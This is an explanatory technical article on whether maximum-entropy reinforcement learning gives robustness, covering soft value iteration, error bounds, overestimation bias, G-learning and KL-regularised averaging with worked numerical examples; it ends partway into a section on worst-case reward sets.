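# Is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning robust to noise and biased rewards? What the theory proves

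## Soft reinforcement learning and the different meanings of "robust"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, also called soft or entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choice of actions random. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) used its best-known algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, to train a four-legged robot to walk and a robotic hand to manipulate objects (*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*). Researchers often describe agents trained this way as robust, meaning roughly that they keep working when something in the problem is noisy or wrong. Whether mathematics supports that claim depends heavily on what is noisy or wrong.

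### Markov decision processes and value iteration

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set A of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state.

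Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that discounting by γ is like giving the process a 1−γ chance of ending permanently at each step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

To find the best policy when r and P are known, one can use value iteration. Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Start with any guess for Q and keep replacing it:

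Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ · (average over s′ of the largest Q(s′,a′))

Suppose a state has a single action, which gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, and γ = 0.9. Starting from 0, the estimates are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10, and each update multiplies the error by 0.9. More generally, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) explains that the update is a γ-contraction, which means that applying it to two different guesses reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeating the update therefore makes every initial guess converge to the same answer.

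### The entropy bonus

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For the action choice in state s it is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

with the sum over actions. A policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0. One that picks uniformly has the maximum, log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions; with three actions and natural logarithms that is about 1.10.

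Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, it is Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If the reference is uniform, the formula reduces to log|A| − H(π(·|s)). Penalizing KL divergence from the uniform policy is therefore the same as adding the entropy bonus minus a constant, so both lead to the same behaviour. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) uses the KL form throughout and treats the two names as interchangeable.

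The maximum-entropy objective adds the bonus to the reward at every step:

maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The temperature α, which some papers write as τ, σ, β or λ, sets the weight of the bonus. As α goes to 0, the objective becomes that of ordinary reinforcement learning. A state's soft value is the expected total of future rewards and bonuses from that state.

Under this objective, the policy depends on the size of the temperature α relative to the rewards, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α. In ordinary reinforcement learning, that rescaling would not change the optimal policy. Haarnoja and colleagues report that a badly chosen temperature can drastically degrade performance. The entropy bonus also covers later steps, so an agent will give up some reward to reach a state where it can act randomly without losing much more. *A Max-Min Entropy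 Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this tendency as aiming for states of high future policy entropy. Seeking out such states has different consequences for safety than acting randomly now.

Levine notes that the same framework appears in the literature as Kalman duality, KL-divergence control and stochastic optimal control, and uses the name "maximum entropy reinforcement learning" for Brian Ziebart's work from 2010. Levine derives the framework from probability, without a bonus. He assumes that each step is "optimal" with probability proportional to exp(r), then infers how an agent probably acted given that every step was optimal. When transitions are deterministic, the result is the maximum-entropy policy at α = 1.

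### The soft Bellman update

Consider a single state in which the values Q(a) of the actions are fixed. The agent must choose probabilities π(a) that maximise Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π). Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier η to make the probabilities sum to 1, gives

Q(a) − α log π(a) − α − η = 0

so π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). This is the soft policy. Put it back into the objective, and the Q terms cancel, which leaves

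V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

The right-hand side, a scaled log-sum-exp, is a smoothed maximum. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the argument for α = 1. Soft value iteration is ordinary value iteration with this expression in place of the largest Q:

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ · (average over s′ of α log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/α))

*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its theory with a one-state problem in which three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, at temperatures 0.1 and 1. We can treat these rewards as the Q-values in some state s′.

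At α = 0.1 the exponentials are e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, e⁹ ≈ 8,103 and e¹ ≈ 2.7. They sum to about 30,132, whose logarithm is 10.313, so the soft value is 1.031. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the soft policy, which puts 73.1% probability on the best action, 26.9% on the second and less than 0.01% on the third. At α = 1 the exponentials are 2.718, 2.460 and 1.105, which sum to 6.283. The soft value is 1.838 and the probabilities are 43.3%, 39.1% and 17.6%.

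| | Ordinary | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of s′ | 1.000 | 1.031 | 1.838 |
| Probability of the best action | 100% | 73.1% | 43.3% |
| Expected reward in s′ | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.803 |
| Entropy of the action choice | 0 | 0.583 | 1.035 |

To finish the update, suppose an action in an earlier state s gives a reward of 0.5 and always leads to s′, with γ = 0.9. Ordinary value iteration sets the action's Q-value to 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The soft update gives 1.428 at the low temperature and 2.154 at the high one. After discounting, the entropy bonus at the high temperature adds about 0.93 to the ordinary Q-value, while the agent's lower reward in s′ subtracts about 0.18.

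### Why the update converges, and how far it lands from the ordinary answer

The soft update is also a γ-contraction, and Kang's proof works for any temperature. Suppose two guesses Q₁ and Q₂ differ by at most Δ anywhere. Then each exp(Q₁/α) is at most exp(Δ/α) times the matching exp(Q₂/α), and the same bound holds for the sums over actions. Taking logarithms and multiplying by α shows that the two soft values differ by at most Δ. Averaging over next states cannot widen this gap, the identical rewards cancel, and the discount multiplies the gap by γ. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is exactly one solution, and after k rounds the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds cut the error at least a hundredfold. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) gives the same result for an arbitrary reference policy, where each exponential is weighted by π_ref(a|s).

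The contraction factor does not depend on the temperature, so in the worst case, errors shrink at the same rate in soft value iteration as in standard value iteration. This theorem therefore cannot explain any benefit entropy may have against noisy estimates.

How far does the soft solution lie from the ordinary one? The log-sum-exp is never below the largest Q, since that term alone already contributes it. It is never more than α log|A| above, since the sum has |A| terms and none exceeds the largest. Now let D be the greatest amount by which the soft value exceeds the ordinary optimal value in any state. In each state the smoothing adds at most α log|A|, and the excess inherited from next states is at most γD. Hence D ≤ α log|A| + γD, or

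0 ≤ V_soft(s) − V_ordinary(s) ≤ α log|A| / (1−γ)

Cen and colleagues reach the same bound by summing the entropy bonuses. The policy's entropy is at most log|A| per step, so its discounted sum is at most log|A|/(1−γ).

The soft value is higher than the ordinary optimum only because it includes the entropy bonus. A KL penalty is subtracted from the reward instead, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the resulting value is at or below the ordinary optimum. When the reference policy is uniform, the entropy-regularised and KL-regularised values differ by exactly α log|A|/(1−γ), and the optimal policies are the same.

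The reward the soft policy gives up matters more in practice. Cen and colleagues show that this loss is at most the same quantity, α log|A|/(1−γ). With three actions, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the bound is 1.1, against a maximum possible value of 10. At α = 1 the bound is 11, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds that maximum.

For small temperatures the bound is far too pessimistic. Müller and Cayci prove that the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/α, at a rate that depends on the problem. The three-action example shows it: at α = 0.1 the loss is 0.027 against a one-step bound of 0.110, while at α = 0.01 it is about 0.000005 against 0.011. So a cool soft policy costs almost nothing. It is also almost deterministic, and whatever protection randomness gives has mostly gone with the cost. (All these bounds need a finite set of actions. For continuous ones, such as motor torques, an integral replaces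 the sum and log|A| has no direct counterpart.)

### The robust objective

Robustness has a precise meaning in the theory. Call the rewards and transition probabilities that the agent trains on nominal, and collect the alternatives one wants protection against in an uncertainty set U. The robust objective is

maximise over π: the minimum over (P,r) in U of the expected return of π under P and r

One can read it as a game where the agent commits to a policy and an imagined adversary then picks the worst member of U. The set usually contains everything within some distance of the nominal model. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) calls that distance the adversary's budget ε. The guarantee is called reward robustness if only the rewards vary, and dynamics robustness if only the transition probabilities do.

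The robust objective can change which action is chosen. Suppose one action has a nominal reward of 1.0 and another has 0.9. If U allows the first reward to drop by up to 0.3 and the second by up to 0.1, the worst cases are 0.7 and 0.8, so the robust choice is the second action, even though its nominal reward is lower. If the two allowed drops are swapped, the robust choice is the first action. A robustness guarantee is therefore relative to a set, and the claim that a method is robust is incomplete unless it specifies that set.

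The maximum-entropy objective contains no minimum and no uncertainty set. Anyone who claims that it gives robustness in this sense has to show that the entropy term implicitly contains a worst case.

### Disturbances that pass for "noise"

Much of the disagreement about robustness comes from using one word for several problems. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of over sixty test tasks, sorts disturbances by where they enter: the state the agent observes, the reward it observes, the action it takes, or the environment itself. We also need to include errors in the learner's own estimates and randomness that was part of the problem from the start. A delivery robot crossing a yard can serve as the example for all six.

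Estimation noise is random error in the learner's values. For example, the robot overrates the left-hand path because it has tried it only four times and got lucky. The yard has not changed, and more trials would correct the estimate. Cen and colleagues use "robust" in this sense when they show that their algorithm still converges, up to an error floor, with inexact value estimates. Random noise in the observed reward also counts as estimation noise if it averages to zero, because it affects the agent only through its estimates.

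Random transitions are part of the transition function P. If a robot's wheels slip on one step in twenty, both in training and afterwards, ordinary value iteration already averages over the slips. An agent that maximises expected return has nothing to be robust against here, though its owner may still care about the return in the unluckiest runs. Ashlag and colleagues treat that concern separately, as risk aversion, and use "robust" only for uncertainty about the model itself.

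With noisy observations, the robot's camera places it ten centimetres to the left of its true position, so the robot applies its policy to the wrong state. The yard still behaves as before. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) makes this point when it distinguishes noisy observations from disturbed transitions. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) formally draws the same line between disturbances that alter the function from states to observations and those that alter the function from states and actions to next states.

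Actions are noisy when the executed action differs from the one the policy chose, as when the policy calls for a turn of ten degrees and the motor delivers twelve. If the error follows a fixed distribution, it affects the next state just as a particular change in P would, so researchers sometimes use action noise as a stand-in for changes in the dynamics that they cannot model. However, action noise cannot reproduce some changes, such as a dry yard becoming icy.

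The icy yard is an example of dynamics that change after training. The robot learned under one P and now faces another, so its values and policy no longer fit its environment. Dynamics robustness addresses this kind of change, which is the usual concern when a policy moves from a simulator to a real machine.

In all these cases, it also matters whether the disturbance was present during training. Action noise that was present then is just another source of random transitions, which the agent has learned to handle, so *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reserves the word "robustness" for safe operation under action noise stronger than in training. Intent matters too, because a random gust and an opponent who picks the worst possible gust call for different guarantees.

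An agent that tolerates one kind of disturbance does not necessarily tolerate another. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) found that all the agents it tested, including ordinary ones, coped to some degree with disturbed actions but were more vulnerable to disturbed dynamics and observations. Testing them with action noise alone would have made them look more robust than they were.

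### Reward bias

Unlike all of these problems, reward bias is a systematic gap between the reward used in training and the reward the designers intended. Suppose the robot earns reward for distance driven, but its owner wants parcels delivered. Even with perfect sensors, exact motors, an unchanged yard and correct value estimates, the robot will drive in circles instead of delivering parcels.

More data reduces estimation noise but does not remove a bias in the reward. If a reward signal carries random error with standard deviation σ, the average of n readings has an error of about σ/√n, which goes to zero as n grows. If the signal also carries a fixed error b, the average converges to the true reward plus b. In the three-action example, if the action that scores 1.0 in training is really worth 0.5, the agent's estimate still converges to 1.0, and the soft policy at α = 0.1 still chooses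 that action 73% of the time.

Adding the same constant c to every reward does not change the policy, because it raises all values, soft or ordinary, by c/(1−γ). A bias can do harm only if it favours some actions or states over others. Reward robustness is the relevant guarantee against such biases, but it helps only if the intended reward lies inside the uncertainty set. Designers cannot simply check this, because they do not know the intended reward function exactly.

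### Who claims robustness and who doubts it

The most often repeated claim comes from Haarnoja and colleagues, who credit Ziebart with finding that maximum-entropy policies are "robust in the face of model and estimation errors", which are two different disturbances. *A Max-Min Entropy Framework for Reinforcement Learning* states improved robustness as background, without argument, and *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommends random behaviour because it is hard for an opponent to predict. Eysenbach and Levine give the most explicit defence in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), where they prove that maximum-entropy training on a suitably altered reward maximises a lower bound on a robust objective. *Viability of Future Actions* reports protection against action noise, provided failures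 are penalised. Other researchers are more doubtful. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) accept that entropy aids robustness but show that it can mislead agents in tasks that need precise control. Ashlag and colleagues accept that the entropy bonus gives reward robustness, but prove that no entropy term, over actions or states, can exactly solve a robust problem in which the dynamics change.

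## The argument that soft updates tolerate noisy value estimates

The strongest argument that entropy protects against noise concerns estimation noise. A learning agent is not given r or P, so it has to estimate Q from the transitions it observes. Q-learning, the standard algorithm for this, moves Q(s,a) after every step towards the observed reward plus γ times the largest current estimate in the next state. Taking the largest estimate introduces a bias, even when each estimate is right on average.

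### Why the largest of several estimates is too high

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The larger estimate is −1 only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time, and +1 otherwise. It therefore averages 0.5, even though both actions are worth 0. With nine such actions, the largest estimate averages 0.996. This effect is called overestimation bias. Economists call it the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

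The bias is never downward, because the largest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best action, and that estimate is right on average. The bias also spreads, because each state's value is used to compute the values of the states before it. If every state along a path adds 0.5 of bias, then at γ = 0.9 a value can end up 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5 too high.

A soft update gives only part of the weight to an estimate that noise has pushed up. In the KL form with a uniform reference policy, the soft value is α times the logarithm of the average of exp(Q/α). If two actions have estimates of +1 and −1, the ordinary update uses the larger, 1, while the soft update at α = 1 uses 0.434. Averaged over the four equally likely combinations of +1 and −1, noise raises the soft value by 0.217 and the ordinary value by 0.5.

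Softening has a drawback when the actions' true values differ. The table also includes a case where those values are 1 and 0, with the same noise.

| Update | Average result, both actions worth 0 | Average result, actions worth 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum (α = 0) | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Soft, α = 0.39 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Soft, α = 1 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Plain average (very large α) | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| True value of the best action | 0 | 1 |

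In the case with unequal actions, the maximum is 0.25 too high and the plain average is 0.5 too low. The two errors cancel at a temperature of about 0.39. The same temperature leaves a bias of 0.37 when the actions are equally good, so no single temperature removes the bias in every state.

### G-learning

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2016), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, turned this idea into an algorithm called G-learning. They minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, but the steps are the same.

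Before learning starts, the designer fixes a simple random policy ρ, such as the uniform one. The agent then pays a penalty of α log(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)) for each action, which on average is α times the KL divergence between its policy and ρ. Write G(s,a) for the Q-value under this penalised objective. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent moves G(s,a) part of the way towards

r + γ α log Σ ρ(a′|s′) exp(G(s′,a′)/α)

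At a very high temperature, this target uses the average of the next values under ρ. At zero temperature it uses the maximum, and G-learning becomes Q-learning. Averaging is a poor basis for a final policy, but early in learning it avoids favoring actions whose values are overestimated by chance.

The temperature therefore starts high and falls. Fox and colleagues set 1/α = kt, where t counts the updates and k is a constant. They justify this with a continuity argument. If the current estimates are unbiased, averaging gives a target that is too low and maximising gives one that is too high. The target changes continuously with the temperature, so some temperature in between makes it unbiased, as 0.39 did in the example. The argument proves only that such a temperature exists. Finding it would require knowing the true values, and it may differ from state to state. The linear schedule is a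 practical substitute, and they chose k for each task from five preliminary runs.

They also explain that the bias damages the policy, as well as the values, when the gap between two actions' values is about as large as the noise. If the gap is much larger, the agent picks the right action anyway, and if it is much smaller, picking the wrong one barely reduces the return. However, biased values can make even a clearly bad action look good if it leads to a region where the agent overrates everything.

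Fox and colleagues' main test was an 8 × 8 gridworld with walls. The agent could move in any of eight directions or stay put. It could then slide at random to a neighbouring square, with probability 0.15 for each horizontal or vertical neighbour and 0.05 for each diagonal one. In one version, every step had a cost of 1. In another, the cost was random with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. In a third, each run used a new grid with mean costs between 1 and 3 and a standard deviation of 4. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 250,000 updates each, with γ = 0.95. They drew the state and action for each update at random so differences in exploration could not affect the comparison.

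With noisy costs, G-learning beat Q-learning and all the other algorithms tested on all three measures: the average bias of the values, their absolute error, and the extra cost of the resulting policy. The other algorithms included Double Q-learning, which uses two sets of estimates to counter the same bias. An algorithm that always averaged under the uniform policy also beat Q-learning at first, before it settled on the wrong values. The chosen schedules also fit the theory, lowering the temperature to 0.004 by the last update with fixed costs, but only to 0.04 and 0.08 in the two noisy versions. The comparison somewhat favours G-learning, because k was tuned for each task and Q-learning has no matching parameter.

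Another test used a grid with deterministic moves and a cliff along the bottom edge. The noise came from exploration, since the agent took a random action 10% of the time. G-learning reached the correct values faster than Q-learning or Expected SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of the exploring policy. During learning, its agent also stayed further from the edge, where ruling out the downward move would have incurred a high KL penalty.

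### How errors build up over many updates

G-learning's experiments show the benefit on small problems. To see whether it holds in general, one can follow the errors through repeated updates. Suppose that each round of value iteration returns the correct update plus an error εₜ, which may differ between states. Write ‖x‖ for the largest absolute value of x over all states, and V* for the ordinary optimal values. Since each update shrinks earlier errors by γ, after N rounds

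‖V_N − V*‖ ≤ Σ γᴺ⁻ᵗ‖εₜ‖ + γᴺ‖V₀ − V*‖

If no error exceeds ε, the sum is at most ε/(1−γ). Acting greedily on values that are wrong by δ loses at most 2γδ/(1−γ), so the final policy can lose up to 2γε/(1−γ)². For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1.8, and the maximum value is 10. For γ = 0.99, the bound is uninformative because it is 198, which exceeds the maximum value of 100.

Smirnova and Dohmatob (2020), in *On the Convergence of Smooth Regularized Approximate Value Iteration Schemes*, used this kind of analysis to separate two ingredients of Soft Actor-Critic. One of them, smoothing, is unrelated to entropy. At each update, the algorithm moves its old values only a fraction w of the way towards the new ones. This scales each error by w but raises the contraction factor from γ to γ̃ = 1 − w(1−γ). Smirnova and Dohmatob conclude that smoothing improves stability but slows convergence.

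In the worst case, however, smoothing does not reduce the error in the values. If every error has size ε, the smoothed errors add up to wε/(1−γ̃), which equals ε/(1−γ), the same as without smoothing. Smoothing helps when errors are random, because mixing successive updates partly cancels them. In the paper's gridworld experiment with sampled transitions, which used 30 runs per setting, stronger smoothing made the results vary less between runs but slowed progress.

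For the entropy bonus, they define the gap gₜ(s) as the amount by which the log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum in state s. It lies between 0 and α times the entropy of the soft policy. Their bound is

‖V_N − V*‖ ≤ Σ γᴺ⁻ᵗ‖εₜ − gₜ‖ + Σ γᴺ⁻ᵗ‖gₜ‖ + γᴺ‖V₀ − V*‖

If the errors are overestimates, a suitable temperature can make gₜ match them and bring the first sum close to zero. This is what Smirnova and Dohmatob mean when they say that entropy reduces overestimation. But the second sum then grows by at least as much as the first shrinks. Suppose the update overestimates every state by 0.2. With a gap of 0, the two sums contribute 0.2 and 0 per round, and with a gap of 0.2 they contribute 0 and 0.2. With a gap of 0.3 they contribute 0.1 and 0.3, which raises the total from 0.2 to 0.4. By the triangle inequality, the total can never fall below that of ordinary value iteration, and Smirnova and Dohmatob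 say that the overall bound is the same.

The log-sum-exp is also never below the maximum, so a soft update with an entropy bonus gives a higher number from the same noisy estimates. In the example with two worthless actions, it gives 0.910 on average at α = 1, compared with 0.5 for the maximum. Of that 0.910, 0.693 is the entropy bonus that the agent would collect without any noise, and only 0.217 is due to noise. The soft update therefore reduces the average error from 0.5 to 0.217 when measured against the soft value, but increases it from 0.5 to 0.910 when measured against the ordinary value of 0.

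Smirnova and Dohmatob also combine entropy regularization with smoothing, as Soft Actor-Critic does. Smoothing then multiplies both sums by w and makes them decay more slowly. If Soft Actor-Critic trains stably, entropy is not the only reason.

### Random environments are a different test

Smirnova and Dohmatob's earlier paper, *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (2019), seems to offer direct evidence that soft updates cope with randomness. It treats the entropy term as an error that shrinks with the temperature. If the temperature falls to zero, soft value iteration converges to the ordinary optimum. If it falls faster than γᴺ, convergence is as fast as for ordinary value iteration. If it falls more slowly, the rate at which it falls determines the rate of convergence.

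They then counted the iterations needed to reach an accuracy of 10⁻⁸ on a 6 × 4 cliff grid with γ = 0.9. With probability p, a "wind" replaced the agent's move with a random one-square slide.

| Temperature in round N | No wind | p = 0.15 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary value iteration) | 18 | 24 | 31 |
| (γ/2)ᴺ | 29 | 27 | 32 |
| γᴺ | 166 | 55 | 54 |
| 1/N | 15,691 | 136 | 93 |
| 1/√N | 247,394 | 6,379 | 3,440 |

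Wind slows ordinary value iteration and speeds up most of the soft versions. Smirnova and Dohmatob (2019) describe this as robustness to stochasticity, but no soft version needs fewer iterations than the ordinary one in any column. The speed-up probably occurs because wind breaks ties. Without wind, many routes are equally short. When two actions tie, the soft value exceeds the maximum by α log 2, so it can converge only as fast as α does.

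The experiment does not test tolerance of estimation noise, because the algorithm knew the wind's probabilities and computed every average exactly.

### What entropy alone gains

The bounds so far measure the distance from the ordinary optimum. Entropy helps more clearly if the soft objective is itself the goal, because a greedy policy can switch completely when two estimates change order, while a soft policy shifts only a little.

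*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) makes this argument precise. On the soft objective, a policy's loss equals α times the KL divergence between its trajectory distribution and that of the soft-optimal policy. When the errors in Q are small compared with α, this loss grows with their square. For a single choice between two actions at α = 1, an error of 0.2 in one estimate causes a loss of up to 0.2 for a greedy agent and at most about 0.005 for a soft agent, each measured on its own objective.

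The squared error reduces the amount of data needed. Liu considers an agent that can sample any of K state–action pairs at will and knows the rewards exactly. With H = 1/(1−γ), ordinary reinforcement learning takes on the order of KH³/ε² samples to bring the loss down to ε, up to logarithmic factors. The soft objective takes KH³/(εα) once ε is below α, which is about a tenth as many when ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1. Liu also proves that no algorithm can do better over most of the range. In simulations on a small problem with H = 40, the loss at first fell like 1/√N, where N is the number of samples per pair, and then like 1/N once N passed roughly H³/α².

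This result is limited at both low and high temperatures. To come within ε of the ordinary optimum, an agent has to set α to about ε/(H log|A|), and at that temperature it again needs KH³/ε² samples. Any algorithm that aims at the ordinary optimum, including G-learning, needs at least this many samples in the worst case. Lowering the temperature during learning can therefore help early on or on particular problems, but it cannot improve the worst-case rate. At very high temperatures, the uniform policy is within H³/(8α) of the soft optimum, so the agent needs no data and tolerates any amount of noise because it does not use its value estimates.

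Kozuno (2020), in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reports a similar trade-off from work with Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya. Smirnova and Dohmatob (2019) summarise that work as showing that soft updates at a fixed temperature tolerate errors of any kind, and that the temperature controls a trade-off between final performance and sensitivity to error. Kozuno also constructs an environment in which algorithms that use the maximum perform worse than those that use the soft version. Entropy alone can therefore help, but the guarantee comes with a lasting change to the agent's objective.

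### How a KL penalty on policy changes averages past errors

Fox and colleagues penalise divergence from a fixed policy. Many algorithms instead penalise divergence from the agent's own previous policy, which has a different effect on noise. Suppose that in round k the agent has estimates q_k and policy π_k, and chooses its next policy to maximise

Σ π(a|s) q_k(s,a) − η KL(π‖π_k) + α H(π)

where η is the weight of the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, as for the soft policy, gives

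log π_{k+1} = κ log π_k + q_k/(η+α) + constant, with κ = η/(η+α)

Substituting the same formula for π_k, then for π_{k−1}, and so on, gives the log-probabilities as a weighted sum of all past estimates, with each estimate's weight multiplied by κ every round. With no KL penalty, κ is 0 and only the latest estimate counts. With a KL penalty and no entropy bonus, κ is 1 and all estimates count equally.

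For example, suppose action A is better than action B by 0.1, and five successive estimates of this difference are 0.4, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. A greedy agent picks B after the second and fourth estimates. A soft agent with only an entropy bonus also prefers B at those points, though less strongly. An agent with only a KL penalty acts on the running total of the estimates, which is 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so it prefers A throughout.

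Kozuno's thesis also derives this averaging, using what he calls gap-increasing operators. After the usual soft update, these operators add κ(Q(s,a) − V(s)) to each value, where V is the soft value. By the formula for the soft policy, that term equals κα log π(a|s), so it carries the current policy into the next update just as the KL penalty does. In the limit of zero temperature, with κ = 0.9, the gap between the best action and any other grows tenfold. Independent errors of constant spread grow only about 2.3 times, so the best action is easier to identify. An error that repeats in every round also grows tenfold, so the larger gap does not help against it.

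Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, give the sharpest bound for the KL penalty without an entropy bonus. After k rounds, the policy loses at most

(2/(1−γ)) · ‖(1/k) Σ εⱼ‖ + a start-up term that shrinks like 1/k

This bound averages the errors before taking the size of the result, so errors of opposite sign can cancel, whereas the bound for ordinary value iteration takes the size of each error before adding them. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the first term vanishes as k grows, which ordinary value iteration cannot guarantee. The factor 1/(1−γ) also appears only once, so with errors of at most 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound tends to 2 even if no errors cancel, compared with 198 for ordinary value iteration.

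*StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case with both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. The next table compares the bounds. For the methods with an entropy bonus or smoothing, the error term bounds the error in the values, and multiplying it by 2/(1−γ) bounds the loss of the policy. The same multiplier applies to the other rows.

| Method | Error term after N rounds | Start-up error shrinks like |
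|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | Σ γᴺ⁻ᵗ‖εₜ‖ | γᴺ |
| Smoothing, weight w | w Σ γ̃ᴺ⁻ᵗ‖εₜ‖ | γ̃ᴺ |
| Entropy bonus | Σ γᴺ⁻ᵗ(‖εₜ − gₜ‖ + ‖gₜ‖) | γᴺ |
| KL penalty and entropy bonus | Σ γᴺ⁻ᵗ‖(1−κ) Σ κᵗ⁻ⁱεᵢ‖ | at most about N · max(γ,κ)ᴺ |
| KL penalty only | ‖(1/N) Σ εₜ‖ | 1/N |

In the row for both regularisers, the bound measures distance from the soft optimum. Setting the KL weight to zero makes κ zero and reduces the inner sum to the latest error, so the entropy bonus alone does not average errors. Vieillard and colleagues likewise say that their analysis does not explain the benefit of entropy alone. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Leverage the Average* (2020), their experiments suggest that the KL penalty may be sufficient without entropy and may work better.

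An earlier analysis by Zhan and colleagues (2023) considered only a uniform worst-case error, so it did not account for errors cancelling when they are averaged. Davey and colleagues point out that the resulting bound always favours a KL weight of zero.

### Why averaging leaves systematic error

Each error can be split into a fixed part b and a random part that is independent from round to round, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The weights (1−κ)κⁱ add up to 1 in the long run, so averaging leaves the fixed part at b. The standard deviation of the random part shrinks to σ√((1−κ)/(1+κ)), which is 0.23σ for κ = 0.9 and 0.07σ for κ = 0.99. But a larger κ also makes old estimates fade more slowly. They take about 44 rounds to lose 99% of their weight at κ = 0.9, and about 458 at κ = 0.99.

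If the five estimates in the example were all 0.2 too low, their average would be −0.1 instead of 0.1, and the agent would settle on the wrong action, choosing it with higher probability after each further round. Averaging does not remove errors of this kind, which arise when a neural network cannot represent the true values, when a data set keeps leaving out the same transitions, or when the reward is biased.

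In practice, errors fall somewhere between fixed and independent. Deep reinforcement learning usually starts each round from the previous round's network and reuses much of the same data, so an error in one round tends to persist into the next. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real errors cancel.

Davey and colleagues tested it on small control problems, including Pendulum and MountainCar, for which the ShinRL library can compute the exact Q-function. They trained a neural network for 5,000 gradient steps per round, with a KL weight of 1 and an entropy weight of 0.03, which makes κ about 0.97. After each round they compared the largest error in the latest estimate with the largest error in the weighted average of recent estimates. Over 50 random seeds, the error in the weighted average became the smaller of the two as training went on. So some of the error cancels even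 when the same network and data carry over between rounds. With fully independent errors and a long memory, the standard deviation of the error would have fallen to about 12% of its original size, and correlated errors should fall by less.

Their larger experiments also separate the KL penalty's effect on performance from that of the entropy bonus. Their algorithm, StaQ, stores the last M Q-functions and acts on their weighted average. At M = 1 it has an entropy bonus but no KL penalty, much like a version of Soft Actor-Critic for discrete actions. Davey and colleagues ran StaQ on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 20 seeds per game and up to 5 million steps. At M = 1 it was sometimes unstable, and its performance could collapse. Results improved as M increased, and from M = 300 on they were almost identical to those of a version that kept every Q-function. All these versions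 had the entropy bonus, so the improvement came from the memory of past estimates that the KL penalty adds. It is unclear from the scores alone how much of the improvement came from errors cancelling out, because a longer memory also makes the policy change more slowly.

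## The argument that an entropy bonus is a worst case over rewards

Averaging past estimates does not help against a biased reward, but a separate argument addresses that case. A short proof shows that expected reward plus an entropy bonus equals the lowest expected reward over a set of altered reward functions, so an agent that maximises this sum also maximises its worst case over the set. How useful the result is depends on which rewards the set contains, and published versions differ by a constant that determines whether the set includes the nominal reward.

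### From forecasting games to rewards

The idea began in statistics. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, analysed games in which one player picks a probability distribution p and a forecaster announces a distribution q. When outcome x occurs, the forecaster loses −log q(x), which is small if q gave x a high probability. A forecaster who knows p does best to announce p itself, and the average loss is then the entropy of p:

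H(p) = minimum over q of −Σ p(x) log q(x)

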